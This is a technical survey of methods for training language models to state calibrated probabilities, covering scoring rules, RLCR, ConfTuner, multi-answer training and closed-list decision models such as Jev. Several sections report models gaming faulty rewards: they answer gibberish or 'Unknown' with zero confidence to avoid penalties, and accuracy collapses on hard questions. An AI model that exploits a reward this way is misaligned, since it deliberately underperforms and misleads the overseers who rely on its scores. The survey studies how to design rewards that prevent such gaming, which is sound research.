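One way to train such a model is to minimize the squared distance between this average vector and the vector of the right token. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, point out that this objective can't always identify the right probabilities. Suppose three tokens have the one-number vectors −1, 0 and 1. Being certain of the middle token and giving each outer token a probability of 0.5 both produce an average of 0, so both predictions get the same loss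 whichever token is right. Real vectors are longer, but the problem remains whenever the vocabulary is large enough compared with their length. Here the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, and each vector had 768 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues apply the Brier score to the token probabilities instead, which distinguishes the two models. They also keep the token vectors fixed, because training could otherwise lower the loss by changing how much the noisy vectors reveal about the tokens, without bringing the model's probabilities closer to the right ones.

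Jiang and colleagues continued training two small pretrained models, with about 171 million and 140 million parameters, on web pages and on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The table compares three objectives, all with fixed token vectors. Generated-text perplexity measures how well GPT-2 Large predicts the model's output. Held-out perplexity is an upper bound on the model's own perplexity on human text, so it reflects the logarithmic score. Lower held-out perplexity is better, and Jiang and colleagues treat lower generated-text perplexity as better too.

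| Objective | Generated text, web | Generated text, Billion Word | Held-out text, web | Held-out text, Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between vectors | 43.7 | 83.6 | 40.4 | 54.4 |
| Logarithmic score | 53.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 46.4 |
| Brier score | 34.9 | 80.1 | 41.6 | 55.5 |

Training with the Brier score produced the most predictable text, while training with the logarithmic score produced the best fit to human text. Under a second way of computing held-out perplexity, the Brier score did better than the logarithmic score on web pages (27.2 against 28.3) but worse on the other dataset (35.4 against 33.5).

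These results resemble the fine-tuning of translation models, where the output also improved while the logarithmic score got worse. But predictable text isn't always good, since greedy decoding can produce repeating loops that are highly predictable. Jiang and colleagues leave the balance between quality and diversity to future work.

### Changing the target instead of the rule

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, kept the logarithmic score but changed the training target. They asked models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread. They call a model calibrated if its outputs match the requested distribution, which is different from correctly estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

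The experiments compared two kinds of training target. With soft targets, the model trains on the exact probabilities of every possible next token. Suppose it should output 10, 12 and 25 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. With hard targets, a program draws a number from the distribution, and the model trains on that number as if it were the correct reply.

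Both methods have the same optimum because the average hard-target loss over many sampled numbers, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, differs from the soft-target loss only by a constant the model can't affect. Hard targets are noisier, since each example shows only one outcome. Baldelli and colleagues therefore used 1,988 training steps for hard targets and 189 for soft ones. When they gave both methods the same number of steps, they found no statistically significant difference.

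The experiment covered 12 post-trained models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Training used 24 families of distributions, and testing included 12 others, some with several peaks. Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers for each test prompt, sorted them, and measured their average distance from the target distribution's values at the same ranks. Both methods typically cut this error by a factor of two to four. Changing the original models' temperature or giving them a special prompt generally worked less well.

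The training also affected answers to requests that didn't involve numbers. When asked 100 times for something like a random city or animal, the original Qwen3-14B gave different answers only 11% of the time. This rose to 49% after soft-target training and 36% after hard-target training. Across all 12 models, variety rose significantly in eight and fell in three. A random city has no known correct distribution, so the increased variety doesn't show that the probabilities became more accurate.

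The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school mathematics. Most models did worse on a combined test of general abilities, although some of the larger ones improved. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied but less useful replies to open-ended requests. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may have made the models less likely to reason at length. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for most models, so the training didn't simply flatten every distribution.

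None of the six kinds of evaluation compared a model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy. A model could learn to produce well-distributed random numbers and still be overconfident about a diagnosis.

Even so, the results suggest that the choice of target may matter as much as the choice of rule. The logarithmic score produced a wide spread of answers here because the targets were spread out, but it narrowed the answers of the Olmo 3 models, probably because their example replies covered a narrow range.

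Changing the scoring rule can't fix a bad target, as the example of the three diseases shows. If the training records give the disease each patient turned out to have, the best probabilities under any strictly proper rule are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they give the diagnosis a careful doctor would have named first, every record lists A, and the model learns to be certain of A under the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The developer can avoid this without knowing the true percentages, because records of actual outcomes are a form of hard target.

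## Can reinforcement learning reward calibrated confidence, over one answer or several?

Rewarding only correctness gives a model no reason to express doubt, and a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches it only to judge whether its confidence is above one threshold. A model can learn more if the reward also scores the confidence it states with its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

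### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Under RLCR, a model reasons about a question, writes one answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

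p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The table applies this to the patients whose symptoms fit diseases A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It also shows the expected reward when the reward is the Brier penalty alone, and when it is one point for a correct answer minus a logarithmic penalty.

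| Reply | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, confidence 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| A, confidence 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −1.02 |
| B, confidence 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| C, confidence 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Gibberish, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by answering with gibberish and giving a confidence of zero, because the answer is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that two earlier methods carry this risk because they rewarded only calibration.

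Adding a point for correctness solves the problem for the Brier penalty but not for the logarithmic one. An honest report of A earns 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.19, less than the zero that gibberish earns. Answering honestly beats gibberish only when p is above about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero.

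RLCR doesn't restore the variety of answers that models lose when trained with a correctness reward. A model that maximizes RLCR's reward will still name A for every patient, so repeated sampling will never produce B or C. The model's stated confidence of 50% is the only sign that half the patients have something else.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model both, one or neither of those paragraphs, mixed in with irrelevant ones, so some questions were much harder to answer than others. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

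| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error (ECE), HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness has an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as it would if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first one was right, came close to RLCR but roughly doubles the size of the system.

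A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative, so the Brier score is a useful second check. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, against about 0.24 for always stating 62.1%, so its confidence helps only modestly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its average ECE on the other datasets was 0.21, which is too high to treat its stated confidence as a literal probability. Damani and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement.

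Damani and colleagues found similar results when they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%), and the separate classifier also reached 0.10. On other subjects, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.25. Before reinforcement learning, they also tried showing the model 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty. This lowered the ECE further, to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other subjects, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

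Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written discussion of doubts. When the RLCR model skipped that discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies became less than half as long. Asking the model trained for correctness to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The stated confidence can also improve a majority vote. Suppose a model answers A twice, with confidence 0.4 each time, and B once, with confidence 0.9. A plain vote picks A, but weighting each vote by its confidence picks B, by 0.9 to 0.8. On average over the seven datasets, confidence-weighted voting was more accurate than either plain voting or picking the single most confident answer.

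### Which rewards secure both accuracy and calibration

The logarithmic penalty fails, but other rewards might work. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, determine which ones do among rewards that give f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. They want f to rise with confidence and g to fall. They also want the model to maximize its expected reward by stating its true confidence, and a better answer never to receive a lower reward than a worse one.

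Honesty requires the expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), to be flat at c = p. This gives

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

An honest model's expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and by the equation above, the slope of this reward is f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower expected reward, as long as a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. Since f rises and g falls with confidence, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

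RLCR only just passes this test, because a right answer and a wrong one both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty lowers the reward for a right answer at zero confidence to −1, which fails the test. A logarithmic penalty lowers it to minus infinity, which also fails. Damani and colleagues extended their proof only to bounded scores, but an unbounded reward can also pass, because the test depends on how the reward treats right answers given with low confidence. For example, a reward of f(c) = c for right answers and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) for wrong ones passes, even though it punishes confident errors without limit.

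Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the fixed deduction for wrong answers. In a series of quizzes, one for each threshold t, a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states confidence c answers every quiz with a threshold below c and declines the rest. Adding up its points with equal weight on every threshold gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the unbounded reward above. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the RLCR reward. Every reward that passes their test is such a weighted sum, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

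Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on several datasets to see whether models exploit the faulty rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Reward | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | Same, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 64.7 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
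| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 65.1 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | 65.0 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Equal weight on every threshold | 64.4 | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 |

The faulty rewards did the most damage on questions the model was least likely to answer correctly. On hard questions with missing paragraphs, the logarithmic penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 2%, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty did less harm on these questions, as the theory predicts. Under that penalty, an honest attempt scores better than a deliberate error whenever p is above 0.5, while under the logarithmic penalty p must be above 0.65.

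But a faulty incentive doesn't always ruin a model. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, accuracy was 32% with the correctness reward, 27% with the logarithmic penalty and 32% with the doubled Brier penalty. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth also prevented any visible harm, because the faulty incentive then applies only below a confidence of about 0.5%.

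A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. Training with the reward that weights every threshold equally lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the easy DeepMath questions. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies under sound rewards as largely similar, which is true of RLCR but not of this reward.

Sound rewards can also push an imperfectly trained model in different directions. If p is 0.5, RLCR subtracts 0.04 for stating either 0.3 or 0.7. The reward with equal weight on every threshold subtracts 0.032 for stating 0.3 and 0.055 for stating 0.7, so it penalizes underconfidence less than overconfidence. In nearly all the experiments, which also included small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, the models' errors shifted in the direction the theory predicted. A developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous can choose a reward that penalizes it more.

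A reward may also have the right optimum but be hard to optimize. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the training steps that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so it trains the two separately. Tan and colleagues object that the paper's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines correctness with a Brier penalty, but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

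### ConfTuner's supervised alternative

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to train stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer a question and check whether it was right. They then look at the probabilities the model gives to the tokens 0 to 100 at the point where it writes its confidence as a percentage. If token i has probability wᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

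Σ wᵢ(y − i/100)².

If the answer is right with probability p, token i has an expected loss of (p − i/100)² + p(1 − p). The total is an average of these losses, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to p. For an answer with p = 0.5, always writing "50" has an expected loss of 0.25, while writing "40" and "60" equally often has a loss of 0.26. The loss drives the model to a single output, as a correctness reward does, but here users want a single output.

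This loss is computed on an answer the model has already given, so the model can't lower it by choosing a worse answer. It requires only a record of whether each answer was right, not an estimate of the true probability. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which took four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows the ECE before and after training, with a simple average over four other datasets in the last column.

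| Model | HotpotQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

The method worked very well for Llama but left Qwen badly overconfident, even on its training dataset. Li and colleagues note that a proper scoring rule doesn't ensure good calibration in practice, since data, model design and the training process also matter. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, but it started from the base version and used modified questions, so the two Qwen results aren't directly comparable.

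A Llama model trained with ConfTuner can also assign confidence to another model's answers. Its confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. In another test, Li and colleagues sent Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. Choosing those answers by Llama's confidence after training instead of before raised final accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 9.3% for the same number of revisions.

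Both methods still leave the doctor with "A, 50%", which doesn't show whether to test for C.

### Listing several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues extended RLCR to several answers. In their method, multi-answer RL, the model writes one chain of reasoning that covers the possibilities and gives K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier penalty over the K confidences.

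If answer i has a probability pᵢ of being right and a stated confidence qᵢ, the expected reward is

Σ [(1 − 1/K)pᵢ + pᵢ²/K − (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/K].

As before, the best confidence is qᵢ = pᵢ. Substituting this value leaves a sum with one term per answer, and each term rises with pᵢ. Replacing any listed answer with a more likely unlisted one therefore raises the reward, so the optimum lists the K most likely answers. With K = 1, the formula reduces to RLCR's p² − (q − p)².

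For the three diseases and K = 2, listing A and B with confidences of 0.5 and 0.3 earns 0.57, and listing A and C with 0.5 and 0.2 earns 0.495. With K = 3, the model should list all three with their true probabilities, which is what the doctor needs.

The derivation doesn't require the answers to be mutually exclusive. If a blood count and a urinalysis each have a 90% chance of being appropriate, the model should list both with a confidence of 0.9. Sampling in proportion to reward would give each a probability of only 0.5.

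Two extra rules discourage repeated answers and inconsistent confidences. A reply that repeats an answer, such as one that lists A three times, earns nothing. When a question has only one right answer, a reply whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses a separate reward for following the required format, but can still earn the others.

### What multi-answer training gains and costs

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three datasets. DDXPlus consists of simulated patients, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. A modified HotpotQA has one right answer per question but leaves out one or both of the relevant paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that many different programs can solve.

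The comparison below is between single-answer RLCR, sampled three times, and multi-answer RLCR, which lists three answers in one reply. The number of correct answers excludes repeats. Top-1 accuracy is the accuracy of one sample for single-answer RLCR and of the first listed answer for multi-answer RLCR.

| Dataset | Method | Correct answers per set | Top-1 accuracy | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
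| DDXPlus | One answer, three samples | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers at once | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |
| Modified HotpotQA | One answer, three samples | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1,782 |
| Modified HotpotQA | Three answers at once | 0.27 | 0.19 | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer, three samples | 0.89 | 0.27 | 518 |
| MBPP | Three answers at once | 1.38 | 0.48 | 251 |

(The paper's formula for correct answers divides by K, but the values for MBPP exceed 1, so they must be counts and not shares.)

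The model trained to list three answers found more correct ones on every dataset than the one-answer model did through repeated sampling. It also used 35% to 48% as many tokens, because it didn't repeat its reasoning for each answer. The gain in correct answers required training. When Puri and colleagues only asked the one-answer model for three diagnoses, it found 0.49 correct ones per patient, fewer than it found through repeated sampling.

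The main drawback appeared on DDXPlus, where top-1 accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Under this reward, the optimal list includes the answer that a one-answer model should give and assigns it the highest confidence. The drop therefore suggests that the model didn't reach the optimum, perhaps because it had to divide its reasoning among several candidates. The older method would be better for a user who wants only one diagnosis.

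The large gain on MBPP is partly due to a weak baseline. The model trained to write one program got it right 27% of the time, while the untrained model, asked for three programs, got the first one right 37% of the time. The programs are also less varied than they look. In an example from Puri and colleagues, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and they differ only in which intermediate results they store.

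It is unclear how well the method works with longer lists. Puri and colleagues report that the number of correct diagnoses rises steadily as K goes from 2 to 5, but the averages in their appendix fall from 0.78 to 0.62.

### Calibration of the whole list

Besides the confidence in each answer, Puri and colleagues check whether a model knows how likely its list is to contain at least one right answer. They compute a confidence for the whole list, then compare it with how often such lists succeed, using the usual ECE formula. If only one answer can be right, the confidence in the list is the sum

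q_set = Σ qᵢ.

If several can be right, it is

q_set = 1 − Π (1 − qᵢ),

where Π multiplies the terms together. For confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum gives 0.9. The product gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, which is lower because some of the successes now overlap.

The product formula assumes that the answers are independently right or wrong. Suppose a blood count and a urinalysis are both appropriate for the same 90% of patients. The chance that at least one is appropriate is 0.9, but the formula gives 0.99. A model that is perfectly calibrated on each answer could therefore have a set-level error of 0.09. A badly calibrated model could also get a good set-level score if its errors cancelled out.

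| Dataset | Reward | ECE, top answer | ECE, all listed answers | ECE, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Correctness, three answers | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, three answers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Modified HotpotQA | Correctness, three answers | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Modified HotpotQA | RLCR, three answers | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| MBPP | Correctness, three answers | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
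| MBPP | RLCR, three answers | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The confidence penalty improved calibration everywhere, but only the DDXPlus results are good in absolute terms. On HotpotQA, one-answer RLCR had a much lower top-answer error (0.13) than the three-answer version (0.31). Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. The right answer was on the list for fewer than 30% of these questions, so the total should usually have been far lower. Reinforcement learning can reward a lower total only if the model sometimes produces one, and the model didn't explore enough to overcome this tendency.

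The same pattern appears in one of their DDXPlus examples, where several answers can be right. The model gave pulmonary embolism a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The answer key listed nine diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism.

On DDXPlus, an answer counts as right if it belongs on the list of plausible diagnoses, whether or not the patient has the disease. So a calibrated confidence of 0.35 in pneumonia means that pneumonia belongs on the list in 35% of such cases. The doctor deciding whether to test for C instead needs the probability that the patient has C.

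### Is a list with confidences a distribution?

Puri and colleagues say that their method trains a model to produce its distribution over answers directly. An optimal list gives the true distribution if only one answer can be right and K is large enough for the list to include every serious possibility. Otherwise, the list gives only part of the distribution.

A list of fixed length leaves out everything after the K-th answer. With K = 2, an honest list for our patients gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. The doctor can infer from the missing 0.2 that something else is possible, but not that it is C. The reward also selects answers by probability alone, so a list of three will omit a dangerous disease with a probability of 6% if three others are more likely, even if the doctor would want to test for anything above 5%. On a question with hundreds of equally likely answers, such as a stranger's birthday,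 three answers cover less than 1% of the probability.

When several answers can be right at once, the confidences don't determine a full distribution, even if the list is complete. Two tests that each have a confidence of 0.9 could be appropriate for the same patients or for partly different ones, and the list would be the same either way.

The stated confidences may also differ from the model's own sampling frequencies. The reward doesn't link the two, since an optimal model would write the same list every time. The experiments compare confidence with correctness, so they can't show that the list reflects probabilities the model already had.

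Other evidence suggests that the two can differ considerably. *BehaviorBench* (2026) had models predict how groups of people respond, either by answering repeatedly as individuals or by stating the group's whole distribution. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when they answered as individuals. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with that method and last when it stated distributions. For confidence in factual answers, however, a review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that stated confidence was less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence.

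Training on one answer at a time doesn't guarantee that confidences in different answers are consistent either. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies per question from their RLCR model and added up the average confidence in each different answer. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but was often higher on other datasets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Listing the answers together makes such contradictions easier to avoid, but it doesn't necessarily improve the confidence in each answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a small Llama model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.100 on medical exam questions when it stated one confidence and 0.131 when it listed its top few answers.

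All these guarantees also require that the model gains nothing from its stated confidence except the score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that a strictly proper score stops being strictly proper if the model also gets something else for high confidence, such as permission to act without approval.

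## Does giving up free text make calibrated probabilities easier to train?

A model that writes its own list of answers may leave out the one that matters. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that writes no text, only returning a probability for every answer on a list the user supplies. The user has to know the possible answers in advance, but a fixed list makes the model's whole distribution easy to score.

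### What TypeSafe has and hasn't published

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question that software can send about a text or a record. A "Noul" question asks whether a statement is true, and the answer is one number between 0 and 1. A "Choice" question offers a list of options, and a "Score" question offers the levels of a rubric. The answer to either gives a probability for each option or level. A doctor's software could send a patient's notes and ask, in one request, whether the disease is A, B or C, how urgent the case is and whether a blood count is appropriate. Jev answers each question without access to the others.

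*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers on such models that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. TypeSafe says it gave Jev a new architecture and trained it by "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" (RLCD), but it has not published the architecture, training data, reward or loss. Outsiders can check Jev's probabilities against outcomes, so they can measure its calibration, but they can't tell how much RLCD contributed to it. The evidence on training methods comes from open models that other people built with the same interface.

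### Why a closed list is easy to score

Many of the open models are ordinary language models whose prompt lists the options under letters. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 0.40, "B" with 0.24, "C" with 0.16 and something else with 0.20. Dividing the probabilities of the three letters by their total of 0.80 gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three diseases.

The Brier and spherical scores include the sum Σ pⱼ², which has far too many terms to compute over whole texts. For a choice among three diseases it has only three terms, and Jev accepts at most 255 options. The logarithmic score of an answer also becomes exact, because there are no alternative wordings of an option whose probabilities must be added. Developers can therefore train the whole distribution under any of these scores. The software also receives every option's probability, so decoding doesn't discard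 the alternatives.

Easier scoring doesn't guarantee better calibration. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Ren and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write its answer and another to return probabilities over options. Both models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.050 when Ren and colleagues read the first model's probabilities from its answer tokens and adjusted the temperature of both.

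### Rewarding a sampled option

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, explain the method behind one open imitation of RLCD. The model samples an option a from its own probabilities and gets the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the sampled option more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. The average step is

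Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²,

because pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ. The last sum is the Brier score, so on average the model follows half the gradient that would lower it.

Suppose a model always reports probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for A, B and C for the patients whose true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The average reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for naming A, 0.2 for naming B and 0.1 for naming C, so training moves probability from A to the other two. Once the model reports the true probabilities, the average reward is zero for every option, and training stops moving probability between them. A plain correctness reward would keep moving probability towards A.

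The identity holds only if training treats each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains pₐ. If training also adjusted the pₐ inside the reward, it would maximize Σ pₐ(qₐ − pₐ), where q is the true distribution. That sum is highest when p is halfway between q and equal probabilities, which is (0.42, 0.32, 0.27) for these patients.

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows that using the Brier score as the reward for a sampled option fails badly. Suppose a patient has condition A and the model reports probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for A, B and C. If it samples A, the reward is 1 − (1 − 0.8)² = 0.96. If it samples B, the reward is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, because a low probability is a good forecast for a wrong answer. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely. With only two options, both rewards are always equal and the model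 learns nothing. In one of Yuan's runs, this reward cut accuracy on questions about a sentiment scale from 63.6% to 11.1%. RLCR avoids the problem because it scores a confidence that the model states separately from its choice.

### When the right answer is known

If the training data give the right answer, a developer can compute the Brier score directly, without sampling. The table shows how sampling changes the logits, the numbers that are converted into probabilities, for a patient with A when the model reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

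| Sampled option | Chance | Reward | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Average | | | +0.048 | −0.024 |

When the model samples C, the step raises B's logit, even though B is also wrong. These errors average out over many samples. A direct Brier loss gives twice the average step every time, so it reaches the same optimum with less noise. The doubling only changes the learning speed.

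Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained six open models with a direct loss, the sum of cross-entropy (the negative logarithmic score) and the Brier score. On about 10,000 test questions, mostly from sources absent from the training data, the ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.14, so exact training under strictly proper scores left noticeable calibration errors on unfamiliar questions. For questions that lacked the necessary evidence, the training target gave every option the same probability. This discourages false certainty, but when a patient's notes are missing, the right probability for each disease is its overall frequency, and those frequencies are seldom equal.

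*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compared six training objectives on biomedical questions, such as whether a study supports a claim or how severe a drug's side effects are. Deka trained one encoder, which turns text into vectors and generates no text, three times per objective with the same data and number of steps. Deka also tried two output layers. The simple one compares the text with all the options together, and the other adds a score for how similar the text is to each option.

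Two of the objectives, cross-entropy alone and a sum of several proper scores, are direct. The other four build on the published method of Laya, an open model that imitates Jev. This method adds random noise to the logits four times per question, scores each noisy prediction with proper scoring rules, and moves the logits towards the noisy versions that scored above average. It also includes a cross-entropy loss.

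After training, Deka applied temperature scaling, which picks the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out labelled cases. He fitted separate temperatures for different question types and numbers of options. The table shows accuracy on eight kinds of task seen in training, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Each pair gives the simple output layer first.

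| Objective | Accuracy | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2 / 68.3 | 0.038 / 0.040 |
| Several proper scores, direct | 70.7 / 68.5 | 0.039 / 0.044 |
| Laya's recipe | 67.7 / 65.3 | 0.039 / 0.038 |
| Laya's recipe without cross-entropy | not tested / 65.5 | not tested / 0.040 |
| Laya's recipe, corrected | 69.2 / 67.8 | 0.037 / 0.039 |
| Noisy score, exact gradient through the noise | 69.8 / 68.5 | 0.036 / 0.037 |

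Laya's recipe was 2.5 to 3 points less accurate than cross-entropy, mainly because it divides the differences in reward by their typical size. As training reduces the noise, those differences shrink and the division magnifies the training steps, until they are 14 to 15 times too large and outweigh the cross-entropy loss. Removing the division and comparing each noisy prediction with the average of the other three recovered most of the lost accuracy.

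Laya's recipe improved calibration before temperature scaling, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.093 for cross-entropy under the second output layer. After scaling, both had an ECE near 0.04, and Laya's recipe had the worst logarithmic score. Fitting a temperature takes almost no compute, so a lower ECE before scaling is a weak reason to use reinforcement learning. Deka tested the six objectives on only one encoder and didn't tune the settings for each, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one objective is better than another.

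Yuan reached a similar result with a different kind of model. He trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with cross-entropy to return option probabilities, then continued training it with four methods that used only whether sampled options were right. On four datasets with unfamiliar sets of options, the cross-entropy model with one fitted temperature had an average ECE of 0.121. The best of the four methods, with its own temperature, was no better. The cross-entropy model's ECE was about 0.014 on the kind of question it had trained on, so the change of dataset affected calibration far more than the training method did.

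So neither controlled study found that the reinforcement step improved calibration over cross-entropy once both had a fitted temperature. Jev could still be an exception, since its data, size and method are unknown.

Reinforcement learning is more clearly useful when a model reasons in writing before it returns probabilities, because nobody can sum over every possible chain of reasoning. According to Yuan, an open model called OpenJev-RLCD reasons this way and was more accurate than cross-entropy with a fitted temperature, and better at ranking its answers by reliability. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) develops this approach by rewarding reasoning that improves the final probabilities and penalizing excessive length.

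### When only the chosen option's outcome is known

Software in use often gets less feedback than a training set would provide. Antunes and colleagues point out that when a legal office sends a letter to the wrong department, the mistake shows that this department was wrong but not which one was right. They recommend reinforcement learning for such cases because the reward cₐ − pₐ requires only the outcome of the chosen option.

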